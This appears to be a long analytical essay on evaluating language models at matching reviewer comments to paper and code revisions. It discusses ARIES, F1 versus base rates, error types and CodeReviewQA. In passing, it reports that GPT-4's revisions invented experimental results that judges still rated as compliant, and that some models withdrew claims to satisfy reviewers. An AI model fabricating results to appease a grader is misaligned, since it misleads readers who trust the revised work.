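The models could not add evidence, so withdrawing a claim was one of the few ways to satisfy the reviewer. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely withdrew claims under the same restriction, so the restriction can't be the whole explanation. The exact percentages depend on which model counted the withdrawals. GPT-6 Astra also withdrew the most when two other models did the counting, but there was less agreement about which claims it had withdrawn.

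Models are sometimes right to give way. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements in the papers, but most of the qualifications it added gave a careful reader no new information. AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, but people in a small study found the same rewrites harder to read.

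## How much of the gap comes from how the tasks are scored

Two judges rated 94% of GPT-4's edits as doing what the reviewer asked, while its matches scored a micro-F1 of only 27.0 against a fixed answer key. These are different measures, so subtracting one from the other would make no sense. A sceptic could also argue that GPT-4 looks worse at matching than at writing only because the matching test was much harder.

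### One acceptable edit or every real one

A model writing a revision needs only one edit that works. The reviewer who objected to the synthetic dataset might have accepted a new experiment, an explanation or a defence, and GPT-4 could choose any of them. A model matching revisions to comments has to find every paragraph that the authors changed because of the comment. Picking a paragraph that they wrote for another reason lowers its score, even if that paragraph would have satisfied the reviewer.

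The judges of the writing were also lenient, even towards invented results. Many of GPT-4's edits would have failed if they had to agree with the authors' edits. GPT-4 fully complied with 94% of comments and the authors with 68%, so their responses must have differed on at least 26% of comments.

The sets of comments also differed. The judges rated edits only for the 85 comments that had led to a change in the text. The matching test used all 196, and any match for the other 111 was a mistake. D'Arcy and colleagues also report scores that leave out comments with no matching edit, split by whether the authors fully complied with the comment. These scores put GPT-4's micro-F1 on the 85 comments somewhere in the thirties and the expert's in the seventies. Comments without a match therefore explain part of GPT-4's low score, but most of the gap between GPT-4 and the expert remains without them.

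Suppose the researchers had made matching as lenient as writing, and counted a comment as solved once the matcher found any one of its edits. Comments with matching edits have 2.1 of them on average, and GPT-4 found 30.4% of all the true matches. If its successes were spread at random, it would find at least one edit for about 53% of these comments:

1 − (1 − 0.304)^2.1 = 0.53

The same calculation for the expert, who found 76.8% of the matches, gives 95%. Both estimates are rough and probably too high, since successes are likely to cluster on the easier comments. Still, a large gap would remain under the lenient rule.

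### Replies that only the labellers read

Because the answer key draws on the authors' replies, some of its links may be impossible to recover without them. For example, the hospital paper's authors might have explained in a reply that they added a paragraph on how doctors record diagnoses to show that their invented patients are realistic. Someone who saw only the paragraph could easily miss the connection.

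But the human expert also worked without the replies and still scored 70.7. GPT-4 fell 73 points short of a perfect score, and the expert fell 29 points short. If we attribute the expert's shortfall to missing information and an imperfect answer key, about 44 points of GPT-4's shortfall remain. This estimate is rough because it relies on one expert and F1 points aren't strictly additive.

The labellers' kappa of 0.8 gives another estimate of the best possible score. When matches are this rare, kappa over pairs is almost the same as the F1 one labeller would get if the other's labels were the answer key. If the researchers calculated kappa over pairs, a realistic ceiling is an F1 of about 80.

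*AutoSupervision* (Li, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gave models reviewers' concerns and revised papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, with and without the authors' responses. The responses raised GPT-5.5's score for finding the passages that address a concern from 0.633 to 0.702, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score for judging whether the authors had resolved the concern from 0.394 to 0.455. Even these modest gains may be overstated, because GPT-5.5 also produced the answer key and had access to the responses when it did.

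In Metag, the newer matching dataset, models always see the author's response, but GPT-5.6 Sol had a precision of only 27% and a recall of 54%. Part of the problem is the answer key. Two annotators labelled each item, and they chose exactly the same edits only 37% of the time. In about a fifth of cases, one found a matching edit and the other found none. Sundar and colleagues kept only the edits that both had chosen, so a model loses marks for choosing an edit that only one annotator chose.

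They also report a pooled Dice score of 49.7% between annotators. Dice is twice the number of shared choices divided by the total number of choices, which is the same as F1. One annotator scored against the other would therefore get about 50, not very far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 36. Humans would probably score higher on the final dataset, because the 49.7% includes items that the researchers later dropped for lack of agreement, but they did not test a third person against the finished key.

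### The arithmetic of rare matches

A low base rate lowers F1 even when a matcher rejects nearly all the wrong pairs. The figures below show this for 10,000 pairs, 170 of them true matches. They don't appear in the ARIES paper, but follow from the base rate of 1.7% and the precision and recall that D'Arcy and colleagues report.

| | GPT-4, whole diff | Human expert | "No" to every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
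| True matches found | 52 | 131 | 0 |
| True matches missed | 118 | 39 | 170 |
| False alarms | 162 | 69 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| F1 | 27 | 71 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 88% | 50% |
| F1 if half of all pairs matched | 46 | 87 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of non-matching pairs that the matcher wrongly accepts. GPT-4 accepted only about one in sixty, but because there are 9,830 non-matching pairs, it still produced three false alarms for every true match it found.

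The gap looks small when measured by accuracy, with GPT-4 less than two points behind the expert and just below a program that always answers no. Davidson and colleagues correct for this in their tests of factual knowledge by subtracting the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. On the ARIES pairs, this would leave GPT-4 at −1.1 points and the expert at +0.6.

How much does the base rate, which I call *b* in the formula below, contribute to GPT-4's low F1?

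precision = (recall × b) ÷ (recall × b + false-alarm rate × (1 − b))

Williams (2020) explains in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* that precision depends on the proportion of pairs that match, but recall does not. If half of all pairs matched and GPT-4 kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would rise from 24% to 95%. Its F1 would rise only to 46, because it would still miss about 70% of the true matches. The expert's F1 would rise to 87, leaving a gap of 41 points, compared with 44 in the real test.

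Caution doesn't explain GPT-4's low recall, since it claimed slightly more matches than the expert. It had both more misses and more false alarms. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that a change in the base rate can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1. That can happen if one has the better recall and the other the lower false-alarm rate. Here the expert has both, and so would stay ahead at any base rate.

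The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate stay fixed when the mix of pairs changes. The results for added paragraphs are a rough check on this assumption. About 5.5% of those pairs seem to be true matches, judging by the score for random guessing. At that share, GPT-4's rates from the full test would predict an F1 of 38, close to its actual 36.2. The expert's rates would predict 81, well above the actual 70.6. The expert's 87 on a balanced set may therefore be too high, and a balanced set with more misleading non-matches would lower both scores.

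In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend replacing F1 with the average of the share of true matches a classifier accepts and the share of non-matches it rejects. This average does not depend on the base rate, and a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. They also use Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate and ranks classifiers in the same order. J is 0.29 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the expert, so the gap is large by this measure too.

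Balanced accuracy also has a drawback for this task, because it ignores how rare true matches are and so can make a poor matcher look useful. When D'Arcy and colleagues used GPT-4's edits as search text for the BM25 word-matching formula, the search had a balanced accuracy of about 63%, almost as high as GPT-4's 64% for matching the whole diff. Yet the search produced about 21 false alarms for every true match, too many to read through. Collot and colleagues want to choose an automated judge that can estimate how common a behaviour is, but for someone trying to find the edits that answer a comment, the rarity of matches is part of the problem.

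The base rate also affects comparisons across datasets. Metag has about 8.2 true edits among 1,046 candidates, a base rate of 0.8%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, GPT-5.6 Sol would have an F1 of about 49 at the ARIES base rate, instead of 36. Its lead over GPT-4 would then be 22 points instead of nine, though the two tests still differ in other ways.

### When finding nothing scores 100

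The ARIES paper also reports macro-F1, averaged by paper. Some papers have no matching edits because their authors did not change the text in response to any of the comments. If a model also predicts no matches for such a paper, F1 is zero divided by zero. The researchers score this case as 100, but a single wrong match would lower the paper's score to 0.

Suppose a test has ten papers, four of them without any true matches. A program that always answers no gets 100 on those four and 0 on the other six, for a macro-F1 of 40. A model that averages 50 on the six papers with matches but predicts one false match on each of the other four gets 0 on those four, for a macro-F1 of 30. The program's micro-F1 would be 0 because it finds no true matches.

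D'Arcy and colleagues point out this bias themselves. The two versions of DeBERTa had almost the same micro-F1, but the bi-encoder's macro-F1 was 18.6 and the cross-encoder's was 10.7. The bi-encoder accepted 3% of pairs and the cross-encoder 17%, so the bi-encoder got perfect scores on an extra 12% of the papers. On added paragraphs, BM25 had a macro-F1 of 48.0, close to the 50.6 that GPT-4 got with the whole diff, even though BM25's micro-F1 was far lower.

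Leaving out the undefined cases or counting them as zero would distort the score in other ways. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz found that all but one of the methods they compared for combining F1 across parts of a test were biased, especially when true matches were rare. In one of their examples, the same classifier scored 58% with pooled counts, as in micro-F1, and 69% or 73% with other methods.

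The rule for empty papers changes the ranking of the weaker models more than it changes the main result. Over all edits, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 26.3 and the expert 67.0, so the gap is nearly as wide as on micro-F1. The gap is much narrower on added paragraphs, where GPT-4's best score was 57.0 and the expert's was 75.4. GPT-4 looks closest to human level there, but some of its score may come from papers where the correct answer was that nothing matched.

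### Forty-two papers and some faulty text

The ten thousand pairs come from only 196 comments on 42 papers, all in English and from AI research. The pairs are not independent, because a confusing comment or a long list of edits can cause many mistakes at once. Just 20% of the comments accounted for 55% of GPT-4's errors on the whole diff. Replacing a few of the papers with others could have changed GPT-4's score noticeably.

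Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula gives error bars that are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. D'Arcy and colleagues avoided that formula by resampling their results, but resampling can't show how GPT-4 or the expert would do on papers from chemistry or history.

The software that extracted text from the PDFs sometimes rendered the same passage differently in the two versions, making unchanged passages look like edits. One of the researchers examined 50 of GPT-4's false matches and found this problem in 12% of them. Removing 12% of its false matches would raise its F1 by only about one and a half points. The expert read the same faulty text, so the gap would shrink by even less.

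The same check makes it unlikely that the answer key was missing many good matches, because the researcher traced 90% of the sampled errors to recognisable mistakes by the model or the extraction software. An outside reviewer might have sided with GPT-4 more often, but would have had to disagree with the researcher in a great many cases to close a gap this large.

### What a fair comparison would need

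Even allowing for these objections, GPT-4 scored roughly 40 F1 points below a person doing the same matching task. But this gap doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse at matching than at writing, as the puzzle suggests. Showing that would require scoring both tasks on a common scale.

Human performance is one possible baseline. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that models often did better than people at producing text and images but worse at related tasks that tested understanding by asking them to choose among options or answer questions. The ARIES writing comparison was unfair because only GPT-4 could invent experimental results, so the ARIES findings are less similar to these than they first appear.

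Davidson and colleagues tested whether models could produce and verify the same facts, such as the score of a basketball game. They asked models for the answer, and also asked them to accept the right answer and, separately, to reject a wrong one. They averaged the accuracy of the two judgements to score verification. Models did better at verification, often recognising facts that they could not produce. The researchers point out that the choice of wrong answers matters a good deal, because "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana". In the hospital example, the edit that enlarges the synthetic dataset would be a plausible wrong answer, like "London".

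A similar test for revisions would use comments that a writer can answer from the paper alone. D'Arcy and colleagues judged about half of the comments they rated to be of this kind. A model and a person would each write an edit for every comment. Experts would decide, without knowing who wrote each edit, whether it was correct and resolved the comment. The model and another person would then judge the same edits, mixed with near misses from the same paper, and the researchers would compare their verdicts with the experts'.

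This would test verification instead of matching, because an edit written for the test has no hidden history for the judge to work out. A separate test of matching could give people and models the authors' replies and use several experts to establish how well people do. D'Arcy and colleagues already had GPT-4's edits and two experts to rate them, but did not ask GPT-4 to judge its own edits.

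## What goes wrong when a model matches comments to edits

GPT-4 made roughly 170 false matches when it read the whole diff. One of the ARIES researchers sorted a random sample of 50 by type of mistake (D'Arcy et al.). The first example below is invented for the hospital paper.

| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The edit shares a topic or some words with the comment but doesn't address it | 40% | A reviewer objects to the synthetic dataset, and GPT-4 picks a new sentence about the software that produced it |
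| GPT-4 goes by text that was already in the paper or that the authors deleted | 28% | A reviewer asks for experiments on CIFAR10 (a standard set of small labelled images), and GPT-4 picks an edit to a paragraph that already covered one |
| GPT-4 lists too many edits in a row | 28% | Edits 17 and 18 are relevant, and GPT-4 adds 19, 20 and 21 |
| The software extracted the text badly | 12% | An unchanged passage looks like an edit |

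The types overlap, and 10% of the false matches fitted none of them. Only one person sorted the matches, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed. With 50 cases, the true share of the largest type could easily be 30% or 50%. The labels also describe wrong matches without proving what caused them. If a paragraph repeats the reviewer's words and also comes right after a correct match, GPT-4 could have picked it for either reason.

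The sample also leaves out the true matches that GPT-4 missed, about 125 of 180, which lowered its score more than the false matches did. Removing every false match would have raised its F1 from 27 to about 47, while removing every miss instead would have raised it to about 68. D'Arcy and colleagues describe the misses only in general terms, saying that they often occurred when the comment and the edit had little language in common. For example, GPT-4 may fail to match a request for implementation details with an edit that adds a link to the code.

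### Shared wording in place of relevance

GPT-4 could make both kinds of error for the same reason. If it treats shared words or a shared topic as a sign that an edit answers a comment, it will accept edits that resemble the comment without answering it and miss edits that answer it in different words. In the hospital example, it would accept the sentence about the software behind the synthetic dataset and miss the new experiment on admission records.

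Shared wording is a poor guide to which edit answers a comment. In the hand-labelled ARIES data, the vocabulary of a comment and its matching edit overlaps by only 6.6% on average. GPT-4 must be using more than shared words, since it scored more than twice as high as BM25, which relies on them alone.

Research on search engines, where models increasingly replace the people who judge whether a passage answers a user's query, offers better evidence that models rely on shared words. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) compared the labels of several models with those of human judges. Among both the passages that humans judged relevant and those they judged irrelevant, query words were more common in the ones the models accepted than in the ones they rejected. The ARIES errors would lead us to expect this pattern, but it is only a correlation. The study therefore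 also inserted query words into passages that didn't answer the query, and found that this could fool models into labelling them relevant.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated wording from meaning more carefully. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and models had judged irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence said that "these orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives, which answers the question without using its words. Another used "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words that appear together, and a third repeated the query. They conclude that the models' judgements can be highly sensitive to surface wording.

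The tests covered only small open models, with three to eight billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to GPT-4 or its successors. The small models also generally accepted passages too readily. On a yes-or-no scale, they wrongly accepted 19% to 45% of passages and wrongly rejected 2% to 11%. Their average confidence was above 95% even when they were wrong, so discarding the less confident answers would not have removed many mistakes.

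Unlike edits, authors' replies to reviewers often echo the criticism. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) matched criticisms to the passages of the replies that answer them, to get training data for a model that writes reviews. Software first found candidate passages from their layout and wording, and a language model then chose among them by meaning. To check the matches, two annotators marked the right passage for each of 794 criticisms from 50 papers, and the researchers settled any disagreements. A match counted as correct if the chosen passage and the right one shared at least half of their combined tokens. Precision was 95% and recall 93%, for an F1 of 0.94.

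That is equivalent to 94 on the scale where GPT-4 scored 27.0, but the tasks differ in more than wording. Ma and colleagues checked only matches that had passed automatic filters and a confidence threshold, which may have removed many of the hardest cases. Most of a reply answers a criticism, whereas most edits in a revised paper answer none of the listed comments. Authors also tend to make clear in a reply which point they are addressing. However, the filters also removed passages that consisted largely of the reviewer's own words, so the high score doesn't come from matching quotations to their source.

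Ma and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to long paragraphs that answer several criticisms, to generic replies, and to replies that use different terms from the review. In ARIES, GPT-4 also tended to miss matches when the comment and the edit used different terms.

Yu and colleagues' method would work for comments and edits too. A researcher could take an edit that has nothing to do with the comment about the synthetic dataset and add one of these sentences:

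- "[+The appendix lists the file names of the synthetic dataset.+]"
- "[+We repeat all tests on admission records from a public hospital.+]"

A model that relies on shared wording will probably accept the edit with the file names and reject the one with the admission records. Both sentences are new text, and the model would judge one edit at a time, so neither a misread diff nor a long list could cause the mistake.

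### Unchanged text that looks like an answer

When authors revise an existing paragraph, the diff shows its unchanged text alongside the changes, and only a few brackets and signs distinguish the two. A model could easily find the content a reviewer asked about but miss that it was there before the revision, as in the edit that enlarged the synthetic dataset.

Newer models can clearly read the marks. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 real changes to computer programs. Models had to produce the new code from the old code and a diff, and the old code from the new code and the diff. Their answers had to match the correct code exactly, apart from blank lines.

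| Model | New code exactly right | Old code exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 93% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95% | 87% |

Even the wrong answers were often close, as the new code from these models shared 97% to 99% of its lines with the correct version on average. When the researchers replaced the plus and minus signs with the words ADD and DEL, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced the new code about as well as before, so the signs don't seem to be the obstacle.

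Glukhov and colleagues didn't test the 2023 version of GPT-4 that D'Arcy and colleagues used, which may have been worse at reading diffs than the models they did test. In Glukhov and colleagues' task, a model also has to follow the marks to produce the right code, whereas a model that matches comments to edits can write a reasonable-looking list without following them. GPT-4 may therefore have been able to read the marks but often failed to use them.

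The ARIES scores give some reason to doubt that unchanged text was a major cause of the gap. Added paragraphs contain no unchanged text, so GPT-4 should have done much better on them if that was its main problem. Its score with the whole diff was higher on added paragraphs, but no more than their higher base rate would predict. The expert did worse than the base rate would predict, so added paragraphs may be harder in some other way that hides the benefit to GPT-4 of having no unchanged text.

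A cleaner test would keep the final text of a paragraph the same and change which parts are marked as edits. The sentence about admission records would be marked as new in one version and unchanged in the other, where the only edit would be a corrected typo nearby. A model that uses the marks should accept the first version and reject the second. A model that accepts both would be ignoring the marks rather than following the reviewer's wording, since the sentence shares no distinctive words with the comment.

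### Text that is missing

To match comments to edits, a model sometimes has to notice that text is missing or that no edit matches a comment. About 8% of the ARIES comments ask the authors to remove something, such as a misleading claim, and more than half of all the comments have no matching edit.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very simple form of this ability in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and the diffs of proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They gave models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. A short program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average micro-F1 of 71.2. The diffs were hardest, and no model scored above 40.0 on them.

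Models found the same kind of material much easier when the researchers inserted lines instead of deleting them. The three models tested this way scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code diffs, although the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and must have stood out.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. At each position, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at every position it can see. The better a key fits the query, the more information the model takes from that position. Leaving out a scaling factor, the share of attention that goes to position *j* is

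share of *j* = exp(query · key of *j*) ÷ sum of exp(query · key) over all visible positions.

A query can find an inserted line by its keys, but a deleted line has no keys in the shortened version and contributes nothing to the attention sum. To detect the deletion, the model has to start from the line in the original and establish that nothing in the shortened version corresponds to it.

To test this account, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the code diffs rose from 35.7 to 64.9, and the other two models tested also improved. This fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the marker also reveals where the gaps are, which would help any reader. A row of underscores also gives the model something to attend to, but it raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on the diffs only from 31.3 to 36.5, while the words raised it to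 46.8, so the marker's meaning seems to matter as well as its presence. The researchers didn't examine where the models' attention went.

The account also applies only partly to ARIES. A diff shows deleted text in brackets, so that text still has keys the model can attend to. When GPT-4 matches a comment to a paragraph because of words the authors deleted, it makes nearly the opposite mistake, treating the deleted text as if it were still there. The account fits unanswered comments better, because the diff has no passage representing the answer the authors didn't write.

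The leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, has no 2026 model in its top four. However, two studies from August 2026 found similar weaknesses. One of them, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), planted mistakes in lists of words that were supposed to satisfy a rule and asked models to review the lists. With false alarms subtracted, the models caught 30% of the words that didn't belong but only 9% of the missing ones.

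*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a GPT model could check notes of medical consultations against transcripts. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by one error and counted how often the model gave the flawed note the lower score. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight versions of the prompt and scoring method, the model gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors checking draft messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The comparison is loose because the doctors were doing a different task.

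Asking the model to look harder for omissions did not help much. It did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. With a single prompt containing these instructions, the model detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the intact ones. With the best of the eight original versions of the prompt, it detected 8.3%, with false alarms on 6.5%. The new prompt also gave the model room to reason, which the original versions did not, so the list may explain only part of the improvement.

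A model could write down what edit would answer a comment before looking at the diff, then check the diff for that edit. To test the attention account, researchers could use only comments that ask for a removal and show models either a diff or two clean versions of the paper. If models fail because deleted text leaves no keys to attend to, they should do much better with the diff, which still shows the deleted claim. If they mainly ignore the diff's marks, it should help much less.

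### Working out what the reviewer wants

A model has to recognise the request in an indirect comment before it can match the comment to an edit. If the authors argued with the reviewer instead of doing as asked, the model also has to recognise that disagreement is an answer. D'Arcy and colleagues measured both difficulties using the 85 comments with matching edits. The table gives micro-F1 scores, and the last row shows the difference between them.

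| | Direct comments | Indirect comments | Edits that fully comply | Edits that don't fully comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.4 | 28.2 | 39.5 | 30.1 |
| Human expert | 78.6 | 61.3 | 71.5 | 77.3 |
| Gap | 38.2 | 33.1 | 32.0 | 47.2 |

GPT-4 and the expert both did much worse on indirect comments than on direct ones. GPT-4 lost 12 points and the expert lost 17, although GPT-4 lost a larger share of its score (30% against 22%). Indirect phrasing doesn't explain why GPT-4 is so far behind the expert, because the gap is at least as wide when the reviewer states the request outright.

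Compliance affected GPT-4 and the expert in opposite ways. When authors had disputed a comment or met it only in spirit, GPT-4's score fell by 9 points and the expert's rose by 6. GPT-4 may have favored edits that did what the comment asked. Its own edits nearly always did, so a paragraph that argues with the reviewer is unlike almost anything it would have written. This would link its weakness in matching to its writing habits, but nobody has tested the idea. Only about 27 comments were disputed or met only in spirit, and D'Arcy and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the expert's gain in particular could be due to chance.

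Other evidence suggests that inferring the purpose of an edit is only part of the difficulty. In the *AutoSupervision* study, authors' replies raised GPT-5.5's scores only modestly, even though the replies often state the purpose of an edit.

Wording and purpose are also hard to separate in the ARIES figures. An edit that does what the reviewer asked will often name the thing requested, so a model that relies on wording could do better on compliant edits without understanding the request. Two of the possible answers in the hospital example do separate wording from purpose. The new experiment complies with the comment but shares no distinctive words with it, while the defence of the dataset repeats "synthetic" but disputes the criticism. A model that matches on wording should find the defence and miss the experiment, and a model that matches on compliance should do the reverse.

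Researchers could also rewrite each indirect comment as a direct request, without borrowing words from the edits. "Only one dataset was used" would become "Use more than one dataset". If GPT-4's score on these comments rose from 28 towards 40, the indirect phrasing had lowered it. If it stayed near 28, reviewers may tend to be indirect about matters that are harder to match.

### Lists that run on

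GPT-4 listed its matches for the whole diff by edit number. After "17, 18", the number 19 is a likely next token regardless of what edit 19 contains. In rare cases, GPT-4 listed numbers beyond the last edit it had been given. It seems to have been continuing the count in those cases, because there were no edits with those numbers to misjudge.

Some runs may be more reasonable, because an author who adds an experiment may well write several new paragraphs in a row. The paragraph after a correct match is then a more sensible guess than one chosen at random. Runs could also help explain why a few comments accounted for so many of GPT-4's errors, because one bad run adds several false matches to a single comment.

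Still, runs alone can't explain much of the gap. Removing 28% of the false matches would raise GPT-4's F1 from 27 to about 31.

Chen and colleagues studied the difference between judging items and listing them directly. They gave models 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. These are the F1 scores of two recent models, with and without a small amount of reasoning before the answer:

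| Model | Judging each word | Listing the words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The models could apply the rule, so their lower scores without reasoning come from producing the whole list at once. Chen and colleagues also had smaller models fill in a form with a checkbox for every word, so they no longer had to decide when to stop. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 0.40 to 0.53 with the form, but it scored 0.76 when it judged each word separately. Shuffling the words made little difference.

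These results only partly fit the ARIES errors. Chen and colleagues' models mostly left words out, while the runs in ARIES are extra items. If long lists also make models leave items out, they could explain some of GPT-4's misses too, but D'Arcy and colleagues don't report recall for single pairs, so we can't check. In the *ABCD-LINK* study, by contrast, models did better when they judged up to 20 candidates together. Whether a word has a double letter doesn't depend on the other words, but seeing the alternatives helps in deciding which sentence a reviewer is discussing, and the same is probably true of edits.

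Reasoning might not help as much with edits as it did with words. When Chen and colleagues had the same two models write software tests from a description, a task with no simple rule to apply, reasoning greatly improved Claude Opus 4.8's tests but not GPT-5.1's. It is also hard to write a rule for whether an edit answers a reviewer's comment. GPT-4 couldn't reason before answering in the ARIES study, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning would help.

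Researchers could easily test for counting by replacing the edit numbers with random codes. A sequence like "K4, Q9" has no natural next item, so runs that come from counting should disappear. Runs that come from a reasonable guess about neighbouring paragraphs should remain, unless the researchers also shuffle the paragraphs. Neither change would affect a model that is following shared wording or misunderstanding the request.

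In one condition of the ARIES study, GPT-4 judged one added paragraph at a time, with no lists and no unchanged text, and still scored 28 points below the expert. Misleading wording and misunderstood requests could explain that gap, but runs of numbers and misread diffs can't. A lack of context could also explain it, because GPT-4 saw a single paragraph while the expert had the whole diff.

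## Matching review comments to code changes

Code is a good place to test whether models write revisions better than they recognise them, because programmers answer comments on their work every day and can run a revised program to check whether a change works. The results are mixed. Some models wrote exactly the right change and then got questions about it wrong, while one of the largest models picked out the right change far more often than it wrote it.

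Before a team adds a change to a shared program, another programmer usually reads it. On GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, and reviewers attach comments to particular lines. Each comment starts a thread where the author can reply, and either side can mark the thread as resolved. The author then revises the code until the reviewers accept it.

A comment on code usually appears beside the lines it concerns, so a matcher has less to search than in a revised paper. But programmers who share a project leave a lot unsaid. One reviewer asked whether it would "make sense to have versions" of some tests with a setting both on and off, which was a request to write those tests.

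### Three questions about one revision

In *CodeReviewQA*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 72 open models on 900 real review comments on code in nine programming languages. For each comment, the models revised the original code and answered three multiple-choice questions about the change the reviewer wanted. The researchers reasoned that a model able to write the correct revision should at least be able to pick it out from incorrect ones.

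In one of their examples, a programmer had used this line to list the versions of Python that a test should cover:

`PYTHON_VERSIONS = [f"3.{v}" for v in range(7, 11)]`

The range stops before 11, so the line produces versions 3.7 to 3.10. The reviewer wrote, "I think I'd prefer to write these out as literals", which means typing each version number in full, and also suggested adding version 3.11. The author changed the line to this:

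`PYTHON_VERSIONS = ["3.7", "3.8", "3.9", "3.10", "3.11"]`

| Question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of change does the comment ask for? | Only add lines, only delete lines, or modify the code | Modify the code |
| Which line should change? | 1, 2, 4 or 6 | 4 |
| Which revision does the comment ask for? | The new line with `=`, `>=`, `<=` or `!=` after the name | The line with `=` |

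To make the wrong options, software blanked out the part of the real revision that a language model predicted least well, then had the model fill the gap in other ways. The hard version of the question used the results most similar to the real revision, and the easy version used the least similar. The researchers checked by hand that none of the wrong options did the same thing as the right one.

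The wrong options here are damaged copies of the right edit, whereas those in ARIES are real edits that authors made for other reasons. In the example, each wrong option turns an instruction to store the list into a comparison, which would crash the program because `PYTHON_VERSIONS` has no value yet. A model that knows Python could choose correctly without reading the comment. Giving models the options without the comment would show how often they can do this.

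### Right revisions and wrong answers

The table shows the best writer in each of five size classes, followed by Qwen2.5-72B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last two columns give scores on the hard versions of the questions.

| Model | Wrote the exact revision | Kind of change | Location | Correct revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.3% | 77.7% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
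| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.0% | 78.6% | 10.7% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.6% | 73.9% | 37.3% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.4% | 74.0% | 58.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.3% | 68.4% | 69.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7% | 79.8% | 58.3% | 90.9% |

Lin and colleagues then looked only at the comments for which a model's revision matched the real one exactly. The five models best at writing revisions still missed at least one question for many of these comments, from 49.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.6% for the smallest Qwen model. This looks like a stronger version of the ARIES puzzle, since the models had written the same changes that the questions were about.

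Part of the explanation is a strict scoring rule. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers asked each question with its options in every possible order, and gave credit only if the model was right every time. Three options have 6 possible orders and four have 24. A model that guessed at random would pass a four-option question about once in 280 trillion attempts. But the rule also punishes models that nearly always know the answer. If a model were right 99% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would pass only 79% of these questions:

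0.99^24 = 0.79

In their analysis of failures, the researchers counted a miss on either the easy or the hard version of a question as a failure. If they treated successful revisions the same way, a model might have needed 102 right answers in a row about a single comment. It also had to answer each question with one letter, so it had no room to reason.

The location scores depend heavily on the format. The smallest Qwen model wrote the exact revision for 30.3% of the comments, which required changing the right lines, yet it passed the location question for only 1.8%. Either it often reproduced a revision without identifying where the change belonged, or the order of the options affected its answers.

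Lin and colleagues favour memorisation as the explanation. The code comes from popular public projects, which are common training material, so a model may have already seen the revised file. To look for signs of this, they cut off each example at random points and checked whether a model could supply the next five tokens exactly. Llama 3.1 70B did so 40% of the time when the example ended with the real revision and 25% when it ended with the multiple-choice options. Qwen2.5-72B showed a similar difference.

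That is consistent with memorisation but doesn't prove it. Revised code repeats most of the original, which appears earlier in the same text, so a model could predict much of the revision by copying. Fresh reviews from private projects would be a better test. If small models still wrote exact revisions but answered the questions wrongly, memorisation could not be the reason.

In the larger models, answering the questions correctly does seem to be related to writing the right revision. Llama 3.1 70B missed at least one question for 49.0% of the comments where its revision was an exact match, compared with 76.5% of the others. For the smallest Qwen model, the figures were 99.6% and 99.8%, so its answers barely predict whether it will write the right revision.

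### Picking better than writing

Qwen2.5-72B, by contrast, was better at picking the right revision than at writing it. It wrote the exact revision for 48.7% of the comments, but picked it from the hard options 90.9% of the time and from the easy options 97.1% of the time. These results are more impressive because the model got credit only if it chose correctly in all 24 orderings of the options.

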